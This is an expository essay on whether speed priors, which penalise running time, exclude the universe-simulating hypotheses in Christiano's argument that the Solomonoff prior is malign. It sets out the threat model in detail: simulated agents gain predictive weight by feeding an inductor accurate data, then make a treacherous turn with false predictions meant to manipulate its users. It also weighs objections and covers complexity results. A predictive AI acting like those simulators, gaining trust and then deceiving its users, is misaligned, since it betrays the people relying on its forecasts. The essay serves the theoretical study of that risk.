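# Do speed priors exclude universe-simulating hypotheses from universal induction?

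## How simulated agents could steer a universal inductor

Solomonoff induction is an idealized method for predicting how any sequence of data will continue. Ray Solomonoff proposed it in the 1960s, and Leonid Levin later gave it a rigorous mathematical form. The method treats every possible computer program as a candidate explanation of the data, gives shorter programs more initial weight, and discards a program once its output no longer matches the data. No physical computer can fully carry it out, but philosophers study it as a proposed solution to the problem of induction, and some computer scientists treat it as the ideal that practical learning methods approximate. In *Solomonoff Induction*, Sterkenburg (2026) expresses reservations about both uses.

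Some short programs simulate whole universes. In a 2016 blog post, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued that intelligent beings could evolve in some of those universes, work out that someone elsewhere relies on Solomonoff induction, and arrange their own world to bias its predictions. One proposed remedy is to penalize programs for their running time as well as their length.

### The universal prior

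A program, for present purposes, is a finite string of bits that a machine reads as instructions. The machine is a universal Turing machine, an abstract computer that can imitate every other computer if it gets the right instructions. In the version that Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, describes, the machine reads its program in one direction and writes output bits that it can never erase. The description length of a program p, written |p|, is the number of bits in it. The universal prior then gives a data string x the weight

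M(x) = the sum of 2^(−|p|) over all programs p whose output begins with x.

(Strictly, the sum counts only minimal programs. If the first 50 bits of a program already make the machine print x, longer programs that start with those 50 bits do not count again.)

Each extra bit of length halves a program's weight. A program p has weight 2^(−|p|), which is also the chance that |p| flips of a fair coin spell out p, so M(x) is roughly the chance that the machine prints x when it reads random bits. *A Technical Introduction to Solomonoff Induction without K-Complexity* explains why this makes learning possible. When every program text is equally likely, orderly histories of the world come up far more often than messy ones, because short texts can produce them. If every history were equally likely instead, the past would be no guide to the future.

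After the data x, the probability that the next bit is 1 is M(x1)/M(x), with a small correction because some programs stop printing. This amounts to discarding every program whose output has disagreed with the data and averaging the predictions of the rest in proportion to their weights. The idealized predictor that does this is the inductor, and each program in its prior is a hypothesis. Some hypotheses assign probabilities instead of printing definite bits, and these lose weight gradually as they predict badly.

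Suppose, to take a toy case with invented lengths, that only four programs exist and the data so far are 0101.

| Output of the program | Length in bits | Starting weight | On the data 0101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0000… | 3 | 1/8 | fails at the second bit |
| 010101… | 5 | 1/32 | survives |
| 011011… | 6 | 1/64 | fails at the third bit |
| 0101, then 1s forever | 9 | 1/512 | survives |

The two surviving programs have weights in the ratio 16 to 1, so the inductor assigns probability 16/17, about 94%, to the next bit being 0. The program in the last row matches the shorter one on all four bits seen so far but differs on the fifth. It has less weight only because it is four bits longer. A hypothesis's penalty in bits is minus the base-2 logarithm of its prior weight, so this program's penalty is 9 bits and the shorter one's is 5.

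The length of the shortest program for a string depends on the choice of universal machine. Neth compares a string of zeros with a string of ten zeros followed by ones. In an ordinary programming language the first needs the shorter program, but on a contrived universal machine the second can. Any two universal machines can simulate each other, so their priors differ by at most a constant factor. That constant can be enormous, though, so there are many universal priors, one for each machine, and Christiano's argument uses this fact.

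The inductor's total loss is also bounded. The loss on a prediction, in bits, is minus the base-2 logarithm of the probability it gave to what actually happened. Sterkenburg proves that the total loss of any weighted mixture of predictors exceeds that of a given member by at most minus the base-2 logarithm of that member's weight. If a correct hypothesis has a weight of 2^-1000, the inductor loses at most 1,000 bits more than that hypothesis does, over all time. This strong result is the main reason to expect good behaviour from the universal prior, but it limits the sum of the errors and not when they occur. A forecast that puts only 1% on what turns out to be the truth uses up fewer than seven of those 1,000 bits.

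No algorithm can achieve such generality. Sterkenburg gives a short version of an argument for this by the philosopher Hilary Putnam. For any computable predictor, we can build a sequence by always choosing a next bit to which the predictor gave probability one half or less. The sequence is computable, but the predictor never learns it.

### Christiano's argument

In *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, the fullest exposition of Christiano's argument, Xu (2020) considers using the universal prior to predict what a person will type next. One program could simulate the person and the surrounding room. Another could simulate the Earth, or the entire universe from its beginning, and then pick out the typing. A third could simulate a different universe, whose inhabitants are themselves simulating ours, and read the typing from there.

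The shortest program for a task is often roundabout, as the last option is. Xu invents a programming language in which the programmer must type every character of code ten times, except inside quoted text. The shortest way to write a long program in this language is to put ordinary code in quotation marks and type only the command that runs it tenfold. Similarly, if another universe is easy to specify and its inhabitants do the hard work of locating the right data, a program that simulates that universe may be the short way to predict the typing.

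Christiano's argument begins with a universe-simulating hypothesis, a short program that runs the physics of a whole universe and reads its output from some place in it. A rich universe can have short rules. Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by a simple rule, can support very complicated structures, and Christiano expects that Turing machines with only two to four internal states can probably produce a universe hospitable to life. If the program runs for long enough, agents with goals are likely to evolve somewhere and spread. These agents are called the simulators.

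In time the simulators learn their own physics completely and find that it is very simple in a certain formal language. They conclude that a program for their universe has substantial weight in some universal priors, and that their behaviour therefore affects what those priors predict. The program needs an output channel, which is the place in the simulated universe from which it reads the bits it prints. It might read one particular cell at fixed intervals, or check whether some pattern is present in a region. The simulators cannot see which rule applies, but they can list the possible rules in order of simplicity and try to control the places that the simplest ones would read. For example, in a grid that began with a single live cell, the location of that cell is an obvious candidate.

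Next, the agents search the universes they can simulate or reason about for places where someone uses a universal prior to make important decisions. They choose one of these places at random, giving more weight to the ones that matter more to them, work out what data the inductor there will receive, and write those data into the output channel. The program that contains the agents is then a good hypothesis for the inductor, which assigns it a growing share of probability as it keeps matching the data and competing hypotheses fail to.

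The simulators then take a treacherous turn. They stop predicting accurately at a moment that matters and output whatever will lead the inductor's user to act as they wish. Xu's example is a user deciding what program to write and run next. A well-chosen false answer could lead the user to build the simulators' successors, and so let them into the user's world. The simulators' hypothesis loses credibility when it fails on the next observation, but by then the user has already acted as they wished.

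The simulators get no feedback, so they never learn which output channel was the real one or whether anybody was listening. In Christiano's account, they gamble a tiny fraction of a vast civilization's resources. Nobody has to run their universe for them to matter, because a person who reasons about what the universal prior would predict is reasoning partly about them. This raises a question in decision theory about whether beings have reason to act for the sake of what someone else will infer about beings like them. Christiano has said that many people's main disagreement with the argument will probably be over this question.

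### What the simulators gain

The argument so far shows only that such hypotheses have some weight. They matter if they have more weight than the honest hypotheses, which predict the data without containing any agent that tries to influence the inductor. If the data come from a camera, the obvious honest hypothesis is a program that runs the physics of our universe and reads off what that camera records. The camera is the observation channel, the place in the inductor's world where its data come from.

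Locating an observation channel takes a lot of bits. The program must pick out one planet, then one device on it, then the moment when recording starts, and it must turn the magnetization of some moving piece of hardware into a string of zeros and ones. Nothing in fundamental physics marks the spot. Christiano concludes that even the natural description of the camera's data is fairly long, long enough to leave room for a cheaper rival. The comparison comes out roughly like this:

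- Honest hypothesis: bits for the laws and starting conditions of our universe, plus bits to locate the observation channel.
- Universe-simulating hypothesis: bits for the laws and starting conditions of the simulators' universe, plus bits for the output channel, plus bits for the chance that the simulators try this at all and aim at this particular inductor.

The simulators' program also needs an output channel, but this burdens it less because the simulators can choose the channel. They look for the place that takes the fewest bits to specify among those they can control, and move their data there. A camera's makers put it where they needed a camera, without considering how many bits a program would need to find it.

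The simulators' other advantages reduce the last item in the second line. An inductor's user cares about one stream of data, whereas the simulators must divide their effort among all the streams they might want to imitate, and every halving of the effort for a given stream adds a bit. They can ignore most streams, such as a record of temperatures inside a star, because those streams guide nobody's decisions. They can also ignore every inductor whose machine gives their universe a long description, because they would have no influence there anyway. This focus on inductors whose prior favours the simulators' own universe is the anthropic update. If, hypothetically, only one stream in 1,024 belonged to an inductor of the right kind, dropping the others would multiply the simulators' effort on each remaining stream by 1,024, which would save ten bits.

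The honest hypothesis in the list above has none of these advantages. Its text has to single out the camera among all the places in the universe, including the stars and dust clouds where no one is making decisions. It also can't benefit from which universal machine the inductor runs on. Xu's rough guess is that these effects make it quite likely that simulators control a non-trivial fraction of the prior when the decision is important and the machine suits them.

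### The dispute over output channels

Many people who know the argument well doubt it for reasons that do not depend on any penalty for running time. In a detailed reply, the researcher Michael Cohen disputes that the simulators could know their output channel. A Turing machine of the relevant kind computes on its work tapes, where the simulators live, and writes its results on a separate output tape. Nothing on the output tape affects the work tapes, so the simulators could not learn from any experiment what their program prints. For each program that prints a 1 under certain conditions, an equally short program prints a 0 under those conditions. In Cohen's view, a location that looks special to the simulators is no more likely than any other to be the one that the program reads.

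Cohen concludes that sensible agents would not try to steer the inductor. They would have to use resources to change their world without knowing how the changes affected the output, and if they thought their simulation would end at the first wrong bit, they would see a treacherous turn as suicide. One can still write a program whose inhabitants believe without evidence that a particular channel controls the output, happen to be right, and act on that belief. But the program's code then has to specify the belief, and the extra bits this takes remove the program's supposed advantage.

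Christiano replies that the simulators only need to guess their output channel with higher probability than a random extraction rule has of landing on one particular camera. The symmetry between 0 and 1 halves the honest hypothesis's chances as well as theirs, so it cancels. The simulators can also make many guesses at once by encoding the same data in the most energetic events in their universe, in clumps of matter the size of stars, near the place where the universe began, and in a vast number of ordinary cameras. If any rule that reads one of these is simpler than the rule that finds the inductor's camera, the simulators have the advantage. Christiano concedes that the honest hypothesis benefits because the inductor's camera exists earlier in its universe's history and has less interesting clutter around it to confuse a search. The simulators also can't use output channels that have already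 printed many bits before life evolves, so they must rely on channels that start late or under unusual conditions.

Christiano seems right that ignorance of the channel does not by itself defeat the simulators. Uncertainty about the channel adds bits to their hypothesis, so whether they win depends on how many bits it takes to specify the camera. Cohen's further objection is harder to dismiss. A program could make the anthropic update directly, by searching possible worlds for data streams that guide important decisions and printing those streams. It would involve no evolved agents and therefore no treachery, and it would share the simulators' advantage over a hypothesis that has to locate the camera from scratch. The question is then which description is shorter, "data that matter to someone's decision" or "whatever evolved agents deliberately write where a simple rule will find it". Christiano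 thought it extremely likely that the second is shorter, since a pattern built to be found should be easier to specify than the abstract notion of an important decision. Cohen thought the two might be close. Both gave estimates rather than proofs.

Xu also addresses the worry that simulators with opposed aims would cancel one another out. Because a hypothesis's weight falls exponentially with its length, the simplest universe whose simulators care about a given decision may outweigh all the others combined. If a hundred were evenly matched, each could act in only 1% of cases and leave the rest to its rivals, which might still be worthwhile if the resources at stake were large. This reply is plausible, but it requires even more agreement among civilizations that can never meet.

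### Wyeth's partial change of mind

In 2025, Cole Wyeth partly withdrew an earlier rebuttal of the argument. The rebuttal held that reasoning with the universal prior is correct, so if the prior gives simulators serious weight then everyone should, and "attack" is the wrong word. In *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, Wyeth (2025) identifies a mistake in the prior. Solomonoff induction does not assume that its data will reach a reasoner. Under its prior, the data could as well come from the middle of a star. People know that anything that makes predictions about a universe from within it must be a physical part of that universe. The prior does not include this information, and a hypothesis about agents who care only about decision makers adds it in few bits.

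Wyeth calls the inductor's universe Predictoria and the simulators' universe Adversaria, and quotes a comparison by Wei Dai, another participant in the debate. Suppose both universes obey the same laws and differ only in their starting conditions. The honest hypothesis must then specify the laws, Predictoria's starting conditions, and a pointer to the right planet. The hostile one must specify the same laws, Adversaria's starting conditions, and a pointer to a simulation of Predictoria inside Adversaria. Neither description is clearly longer, and the simulating machinery adds no length because it evolves as the program runs. Wei Dai suggests that if Adversaria runs a trillion such simulations, they might together outweigh the original.

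Wyeth sees no obvious logical flaw in the argument but still doubts that it works. It requires Adversaria to be simple and to evolve intelligent life fairly soon, because a pointer to a very late time may be long. Adversaria's inhabitants must care a great deal about other mathematical universes, have enough computing power to simulate them, and perhaps coordinate with rival civilizations that they can hardly reason about. Predictoria must be computable, and preferably simple. Hypotheses that predict an intervention must also specify when it will come, and only a limited number of moments have short descriptions. As these moments pass without an intervention, the hypotheses fail one after another, and the inductor comes to assign a low probability to being in a simulation of this sort. Wyeth concedes that this effect may take many years to matter. Wyeth's overall guess is that the universal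 prior probably is not malign "in practice".

Each step of Christiano's argument seems possible, and several have some force, but nobody in these exchanges has formally proved the argument. The risk that hostile agents could control important predictions is still reason enough to look for a better prior.

### Computation at no charge

In *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument*, the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist raises a different difficulty. The simulators live in a computable universe, so they cannot run the universal prior, which is uncomputable, or simulate anyone who does. At best they can study people who use a practical approximation. But anyone who wanted a practical approximation would favour fast programs, and a program that has to run an entire universe before it prints anything useful is extremely slow. The simulators could therefore influence only the universal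 prior itself, which they cannot compute, and not the approximations they can study. One commenter replied that the simulators could influence an inductor without fully copying it, just as an expert on a government panel can guess how the government will choose whom to trust without a full copy of the government. This is true, but it does not show how much the simulators could work out by such shortcuts.

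Whether or not this objection succeeds, it identifies the feature of the universal prior that the whole attack depends on. The weight 2^(−|p|) depends only on the program's length, so a program that prints its answer at once starts with the same weight as a program of equal length that first simulates billions of years of cosmic history. The universe-simulating hypothesis therefore loses no weight for the computation needed to simulate evolution, the simulators' research into their own physics, or the universes that they simulate in turn. A speed prior, meaning any prior that lowers a program's weight for running time as well as for length, would lower the hypothesis's weight for all of that computation.

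## How speed priors charge for running time

A penalty on running time has to convert steps into bits of program length. Suppose a short program takes a trillion steps to print some data and a longer program takes only a thousand. Which program gets more weight depends on how many bits the extra steps count for. The best-known speed priors count each doubling of the running time as one extra bit. This rule comes from Leonid Levin's work on search problems, where it has a clear justification.

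### Levin's measure and Levin search

For a string x, Levin's measure is

Kt(x) = the least value of |p| + log t(p, x) over all programs p that print x,

where t(p, x) is the number of steps p takes to print x and the logarithm has base 2. The logarithm keeps time cheap. A million steps add about 20 bits, a trillion add about 40, and 10^100 steps add about 332.

*Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (Goldberg, Nanashima and Oliveira, 2026) also defines a simpler measure, K^t, which is the length of the shortest program that prints x within t steps. K^t requires choosing t in advance and excludes any program that takes longer. Kt has no time limit, so slow programs still count, but with a penalty that grows with their running time.

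The logarithm makes sense in light of a procedure known as Levin search. Suppose we want the prime factors of a large number. We can check a proposed answer by multiplying, but we don't know which program will find the answer or how long it will take. If we run the programs one at a time, a program that never stops will block all the others. Levin search runs every program in parallel and gives a program of length l a share of 2^(−l) of the total time. (The shares add up to at most 1, because on these machines no complete program is the beginning of another.)

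A program of l bits that needs t steps therefore finishes when the whole search has used about 2^l × t steps. A 10-bit program that needs 1,000 steps finishes after about a million search steps, before a 20-bit program that needs only 100 steps, which finishes after about 100 million. The logarithm of 2^l × t is l + log t, which is the quantity that Kt minimizes. Kt(x) is therefore roughly the logarithm of the time Levin search needs to reach x, and adding one bit to a program's length delays the program exactly as much as doubling its running time.

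### Schmidhuber's construction

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber turned Levin search into a prior. In *Algorithmic Theories of Everything*, a technical report from 2000, he looked for the fastest way to compute all computable strings at once. He published the resulting prior in a separate paper in 2002.

One bad method lists all bit strings in order of size, so it prints a run of n ones only after about 2^n other strings. A better method numbers the programs and gives program 1 every second step, program 2 every second one of the remaining steps, and so on. Some program in the list prints only ones, and its share of the time is fixed, so a run of n ones appears after a number of steps proportional to n. But that share can be tiny. If the list contains all bit strings ordered by length, the first 10-bit program is number 1,023 and gets a share of 2^(−1023), while Levin's rule would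 give it 2^(−10).

Schmidhuber's FAST algorithm follows Levin's rule and works in phases. In phase i it runs every program p of at most i bits for 2^(i−|p|) steps and writes down whatever the programs print. The first four phases allot these numbers of steps to each program:

| Phase | 1-bit program | 2-bit program | 3-bit program | 4-bit program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | – | – | – |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | – | – |
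| 3 | 4 | 2 | 1 | – |
| 4 | 8 | 4 | 2 | 1 |

Each phase repeats the work of the previous phase and gives every program twice as much time. A program p prints x in phase i if |p| + log t(p, x) is at most i, so the string x first appears in phase Kt(x), rounded up to a whole number.

Schmidhuber's speed prior gives phase i a probability of 2^(−i) and weights the programs within a phase by length, as the universal prior does:

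S(x) = the sum over all phases i of 2^(−i) × (the sum of 2^(−|p|) over programs p that print x in phase i).

The phases after phase i have a total probability of 2^(−i), and FAST needs roughly 2^i steps to complete phase i. So all the data that FAST can't reach within about n steps have a total probability of about 1/n. Schmidhuber took this 1/n rule as his postulate and chose the phase probabilities to satisfy it. The universal prior has no such limit because it doesn't depend on running time.

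Schmidhuber also describes the prior using a randomized procedure he calls GUESS. The procedure tosses a coin until it lands heads and, if this takes i tosses, sets a time budget of 2^i steps. It then runs the machine. Each time the machine needs another bit of its program, the procedure chooses the bit by a coin toss and halves the budget. S(x) is the probability that the machine prints something beginning with x before the time runs out.

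He proved that if some program prints the first n bits of a sequence within f(n) steps, then the share of the weight held by programs whose running time grows faster than f(n) tends to zero as n increases. This theorem is about growth rates, so it doesn't cover a delay that happens only once. Suppose two programs of equal length each print one bit per step, but one first computes silently for a trillion steps. At the first bit of data, the delayed program's weight is lower by about 40 bits, or a factor of about 2^40. After a trillion bits of data, the difference is only one bit, because the delayed program's total running time is then only twice the other's. Universe-simulating hypotheses have a very long silent start while life evolves. If that start takes 2^200 steps, no realistic amount of data would make up the difference.

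### Why Schmidhuber wanted such a prior

Schmidhuber wanted to predict the physical world, and he assumed that its entire history is the output of a program. He imagined a "Great Programmer" who computes all possible universes with large but limited resources and would therefore use the fastest method, FAST. An observer in one of these universes can't tell which phase the computation has reached, but should consider later phases less likely because they need more resources. This leads to the speed prior.

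The Serious Science lecture *Speed Prior* illustrates the idea with a personal computer, where most of the data took microseconds to compute, some took seconds, a few files took hours, and very few took days. The illustration is weaker than it looks, because people mostly choose to run programs they expect to finish.

Schmidhuber drew several predictions from the prior. The probability that our universe will last 2^n times as long as it has so far is at most 2^(−n), unless its early history was much harder to compute than its later history. Apparent randomness, such as the timing of radioactive beta decay, comes from a short, fast pseudo-random generator that physicists could look for. Large-scale quantum computers won't work well, because they would need too much computation. The last prediction shows that the penalty also affects honest hypotheses, because if our universe takes a lot of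 computation to run, so does any program that runs its physics to predict a camera's output.

The 2000 report also discusses simulations inside simulations. An observer in a computed universe might build a computer and run FAST on it. If computing the nth moment of that universe takes time proportional to n, the nested simulations can be as fast as the original ones apart from a constant factor. Under a speed prior, a constant-factor slowdown adds a fixed number of bits to the penalty, so nesting alone need not give universe-simulating hypotheses a prohibitive penalty.

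### A more direct version

Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, proposed a variant that divides each program's usual weight by its running time:

S_Kt(x) = the sum of 2^(−|p|) / t(p, x) over all programs p that print x.

Under this prior, which I'll call the Kt prior, a program's penalty in bits is |p| + log t, the same quantity as in Levin's measure. The Kt prior also satisfies the 1/n rule. If a string takes more than n steps to compute, the prior divides the weight of every program that prints it by more than n. The undivided weights add up to at most 1, so the string's total weight is less than 1/n.

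Filan and colleagues also rewrote Schmidhuber's prior in the same form. Up to a constant factor, it gives a program the weight 2^(−2|p|) / t, so the penalty is 2|p| + log t. The length counts twice because of how the GUESS game works. Reading a program of |p| bits halves the budget |p| times, so a program that needs t steps to succeed requires a starting budget of at least 2^|p| × t. The chance of such a large budget is about 2^(−|p|) / t. The coin tosses must also spell out the program, which has a chance of 2^(−|p|). Multiplying the two chances gives 2^(−2|p|) / t.

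Relative to the logarithm of running time, Schmidhuber's prior therefore penalizes length twice as heavily as the Kt prior does. Despite its name, it favours short, slow programs more than the Kt prior does. A program one bit shorter than its rival loses its advantage under the Kt prior if it takes twice as long to run, and under Schmidhuber's prior if it takes four times as long.

An example with invented numbers shows that this can change the ranking. Suppose two programs print the same string. One is 20 bits long and takes about a billion steps (2^30), while the other is 35 bits long and takes about a thousand steps (2^10).

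| Penalty in bits | Short, slow program | Long, fast program | Program with more weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universal prior | 20 | 35 | short, by a factor of 32,768 |
| Kt and the Kt prior | 20 + 30 = 50 | 35 + 10 = 45 | long, by a factor of 32 |
| Schmidhuber's prior | 40 + 30 = 70 | 70 + 10 = 80 | short, by a factor of 1,024 |

The string's Kt is 45 if no other program prints it. The short program keeps its lead under Schmidhuber's prior until its running time reaches 2^40 steps, about a thousand times longer than in the table. Under the Kt prior, it would lose the lead at 2^25 steps. Universe-simulating hypotheses are short and slow, so anyone who hopes to exclude them with a time penalty has more reason to choose the Kt prior than Schmidhuber's.

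### What the priors can learn

A prior that excluded simulators would be of little use if it also stopped the inductor from learning. Filan and colleagues proved the first general guarantee for a speed prior. They score each prediction with a loss between 0 and 1, for example 1 for a wrong guess and 0 for a right one, and compare the inductor with an ideal predictor that knows the true probabilities. If L is the ideal predictor's expected total loss over the first n predictions, the expected extra loss of an inductor that uses the Kt prior is at most

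2D + 2√(L × D), where D grows no faster than a constant times log n.

The guarantee requires the data to come from a distribution that is estimable in polynomial time. That is, some algorithm can calculate the probability of any string to within a constant factor, in a time that is at most a fixed power of the string's length. The estimates must also behave like probabilities, except that they may add up to less than 1. The constant in D depends on the distribution, so the guarantee doesn't limit the loss after any particular number of predictions.

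L can't exceed n, so the extra loss grows at most like √(n log n), and the average extra loss per prediction shrinks towards zero. If the data are deterministic, the ideal predictor loses nothing and the inductor makes at most a constant times log n errors. This is only slightly worse than the universal prior, whose total errors stay below a fixed number. The bound doesn't rule out a treacherous hypothesis causing one of those few errors at a bad moment.

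The logarithm comes from the time penalty. Suppose the true program p prints n bits in n^3 steps. Its total penalty under the Kt prior is |p| + 3 log n, where |p| is its length in bits. After a million bits of data, the time term adds only about 60 bits. If the penalty grew much faster with running time, the guarantee could fail.

Random data need an extra step in the proof. Filan and colleagues build a machine that turns programs into strings, with short programs for likely strings. A string with estimated probability q has a program at most two bits longer than −log q. A fair coin gives every sequence of n tosses a probability of 2^(−n), so a typical sequence needs a program of about n bits, which has to contain the outcomes.

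This step fails for Schmidhuber's prior, because the bits that record random outcomes count twice. For n coin tosses, the penalty is about 2n bits, compared with about n under the Kt prior. The resulting limit on the loss grows as fast as the number of predictions, so it gives no useful guarantee. For deterministic data that some program can print in polynomial time, Filan and colleagues proved that Schmidhuber's prior also leads to at most a constant times log n errors. They left the random case open but suspected that no similar guarantee holds.

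Schmidhuber might not mind, since he thinks apparent noise comes from a short, fast program. Anyone who doubts this has a good reason to prefer the Kt prior, because camera data always contain some noise.

### The cost of computing the priors

Unlike the universal prior, both speed priors are computable to any desired accuracy, by running the phases of FAST until the programs still to come can't change the answer much. Filan and colleagues worked out how long this takes for a string of n bits:

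| Kind of data | Schmidhuber's prior | Kt prior |
|---|---|---|
| Any string | exponential in n | doubly exponential in n |
| Sequence that some program prints in polynomial time | polynomial in n | exponential in a power of n |

The Kt prior takes longer to approximate than Schmidhuber's prior because long programs have more influence on it. After phase k, the remaining phases can add at most 2^(−k) to Schmidhuber's prior, so each phase halves the possible error. For the Kt prior, the programs longer than k bits could together add as much as 1/(k + 1), so the error might shrink very slowly, and the number of phases needed could itself be exponential in n.

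Filan and colleagues also proved that no algorithm can approximate either prior in polynomial time on every string. Their proof reuses Putnam's trick of building a sequence by always choosing the bit to which the algorithm assigns the lower probability. If the algorithm ran in polynomial time, some program could print this sequence in polynomial time, so an inductor that always guessed the bit with the higher probability should make only about log n errors in the first n bits. But all its guesses would be wrong, because the sequence always contains the other bit.

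Speed priors are computable, so nostalgebraist's objection that simulators can't run the inductor's prior no longer applies, but running it would take a long time. Suppose an honest program p prints the data in f(n) steps. The method of Filan and colleagues then needs at least about 2^(2|p|) × f(n) steps to compute Schmidhuber's prior on those data. The logarithm of that is 2|p| + log f(n), which is the honest program's entire penalty. If simulators reproduced the inductor's calculation this way, their hypothesis would incur that penalty for running time alone, plus a further penalty for its own length. To compete with the honest hypothesis, they would need a much faster way to work out what the inductor will predict.

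Under the same formula, a polynomial-time computation can still take impractically long. If the honest program has 100 bits, the factor 2^(2|p|) is 2^200, or about 10^60.

### Recent results on time-bounded prediction

Recent work has clarified why limiting the running time of hypotheses doesn't make the inductor itself fast. Much of it uses a fixed time limit instead of a penalty that grows with running time. Goldberg and colleagues describe a time-bounded universal distribution, which is the distribution of outputs from a universal machine that is fed random bits and stopped after t steps. A predictor can keep the runs that match the data so far and base its prediction on what they print next.

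Shuichi Hirahara and Mikito Nanashima show, in a theorem that Goldberg and colleagues present, that this kind of prediction would be efficient if we could efficiently estimate time-bounded Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that prints a string within a time limit. Their predictor gives programs the distant past as input and requires them to reproduce only a short recent stretch. This avoids the very slow search for programs that reproduce the whole history.

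That efficient estimate probably doesn't exist. Much of modern cryptography depends on one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. They couldn't exist if an algorithm could efficiently extend any sequence under the time-bounded distribution. For example, a pseudo-random generator stretches a short secret key into a long sequence that looks random. The program that contains the key is short and fast, so a speed prior penalizes it only slightly, and an ideal inductor would soon predict the sequence well. A practical algorithm that could do the same would break the generator.

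*Learning with Simulators* (2026) describes a method that needs only approximate samples from the time-bounded distribution, not exact probabilities. But under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient algorithm can draw such samples that agree with arbitrary past data.

Goldberg and colleagues report that nobody has proved that deciding whether a string's Kt is below a given number takes more than polynomial time, although most of the evidence suggests it does. Researchers have proved hardness for a randomized version of Kt, in which the program may use random bits and must print the string with probability at least two-thirds.

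If the cryptographic assumptions are right, any practical predictor can only approximate a speed prior, just as it can only approximate the universal prior. We would then need a separate argument to show that guarantees about which hypotheses have the most weight under the exact prior also hold for the approximation.

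## The case that time penalties exclude universe simulators

Universe-simulating hypotheses can be very short. In *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, Xu guesses that 16 bytes, or 128 bits, might be about enough to specify the Game of Life, a starting pattern that leads to intelligent life, and a rule for reading one cell. Xu's plausible range for such universes is 10 to 1,000 bytes. These figures leave out running time. Supporters of speed priors argue that these programs would run for so long that the time penalty would cancel the advantage of being short.

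### What the program has to compute

Before the program prints its first useful bit, it has to do all of the following:

1. Run the physics of a universe until life evolves and produces a civilization.
2. Keep running it while the civilization works out the exact laws and starting conditions of its own universe.
3. Run the civilization's survey of other universes, in which it looks for inductors that guide important decisions and whose priors favour its universe.
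4. Run its prediction of the data that one of those inductors will receive.
5. Run the machinery that writes the prediction into an output channel.

A civilization could divide its survey among 10^40 computers and finish within a year of its own time, but the program that simulates its universe has to work through every step on every one of those computers. It also has to simulate the stars and dust around them.

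The time penalty is the logarithm of the total number of steps, so the tasks on the list add less to it than they seem to. If evolution takes 2^200 steps and another task takes 2^200 more, the total is 2^201, so the second task adds only one bit. Computation inside a simulated universe raises the penalty faster, because the numbers of steps multiply. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the survey takes 2^170 steps on the simulators' computers, and that the program needs 2^60 steps for each of them because it has to run everything else too. The survey then takes the program 2^230 steps, and the time penalty is 230 bits.

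A speed prior also takes away the simulators' unlimited time. Xu's reading rule samples a cell at intervals of some huge number of time steps, and under the universal prior we can pick whichever huge number has the shortest description. The number 2^(2^20) takes only a few symbols to write and would give a civilization ample time. Under Kt, waiting that many steps adds 2^20 bits, over a million. Only universes that produce capable simulators fairly soon could still compete.

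The same change weakens some of Xu's replies to other objections. One objection is that simulators couldn't simulate the Earth fast enough to control a cell that the program reads at every time step. Xu replies that they could work out their predictions first and broadcast them later, but under a speed prior, the work they do in advance still counts towards the program's running time. Another objection is that the simulators would rather use their computing power for things they value directly. Xu replies that the amount needed is largely fixed, that it could bring influence over many universes, and that some civilizations will have computing power to spare. But the more computing power the simulators use, the more steps their program takes to run, however much they have available.

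Xu suggests that an inductor's user could try to make the simulators' work harder still by choosing the universal machine according to very precise historical data. Simulators would then have to reproduce that history to learn which machine the user chose, and if they couldn't, they would lose the anthropic update. Under the universal prior, reproducing the history only uses up the simulators' resources, whereas a speed prior would also lower their hypothesis's weight. Xu warns that precise histories may be easy to simulate from some universes, and that civilizations in different universes might find ways to coordinate.

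### Why simulators can't catch up with themselves

Speed can matter to the simulators even if the prior ignores it. *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument* considers simulators who try to watch an inductor by simulating it. The inductor runs many programs, including the one that contains the simulators. A faithful simulation of the inductor therefore contains a copy of the simulators' universe, which contains another simulation of the inductor, and so on. Each level runs more slowly than the one outside it, because it must also compute galaxies and rival programs that are irrelevant to the task. By the time the simulators see the inductor read a particular bit, they will have written it long ago and can't change it.

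They might avoid the delay by using shortcuts. If a program has used an output channel once, they can guess that it will use the same channel again. Deciding what to write there is harder, since they would have to forecast events in the inductor's world over a very long period. The attack therefore requires a gap between the computing power needed to run a prior and the power needed to understand it well enough to control it.

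The commenter who compared the simulators to an expert on a government panel thinks such gaps are common, because most problems have many algorithms that differ greatly in efficiency. They accept that an inductor with the most efficient possible algorithm shouldn't have this problem, since no agent inside it could predict better than the alternatives. But this doesn't help supporters of speed priors much, because the known methods for computing those priors are very slow.

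### What supporters have claimed

In a short passage on the speed prior, Xu writes that a time penalty "might reduce the relative weighting" of universes with simulators, because their programs have to run for so long before they predict anything well. Other programs could then dominate. Xu adds that a universe with very fast simulators might still outweigh the others.

The passage also reports an argument by the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger that even fast programs may be dangerous. A fast way to solve a classification problem might be to search for a neural network and use whichever one the search finds. Searching for a fast network could take longer, so the fastest program overall might use a slow one. The slow network could use its extra running time for an attack. Hypotheses that have to simulate billions of years of evolution don't escape the time penalty this way, but the argument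 shows that penalizing a program's total time doesn't make every part of it efficient.

Some commenters on Xu's post were more confident. One thought that penalizing a combination of running time, memory use and program length "mostly kills" the argument, since simulating a universe takes so much time and memory. If the memory penalty were logarithmic too, it would add less than this suggests. A program can't use many more memory cells than it takes steps, so adding the memory penalty could at most roughly double the time penalty.

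Another commenter proposed weighting each program in proportion to 2^(−T), where T is its number of steps. The commenter reasoned that nobody can run every program to completion, so a practical method has to take a large sample of programs and advance each by one step at a time. The proposed weight would exclude universe simulators, because a program that takes 2^200 steps would have a penalty of 2^200 bits. But the commenter's reason supports a much milder penalty. Levin search also runs all programs side by side, and it leads to dividing a program's weight by T. With a weight of 2^(−T), a program that computed its predictions, taking ten steps for each bit, would lose ten bits of weight per bit of data, and a program that simply contained the data could easily outweigh it.

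A third commenter estimated how many programs a physical computer could ever test. Suppose each of the universe's roughly 10^80 atoms tests one program per Planck time, the shortest time with a clear meaning in current physics, for the 10^110 years until the universe runs down. That period contains about 10^161 Planck times, so the atoms could run about 10^241 tests, or about 2^800, enough to try every program of up to roughly 800 bits. The commenter concluded that running anything like Solomonoff induction on interesting models may be physically impossible.

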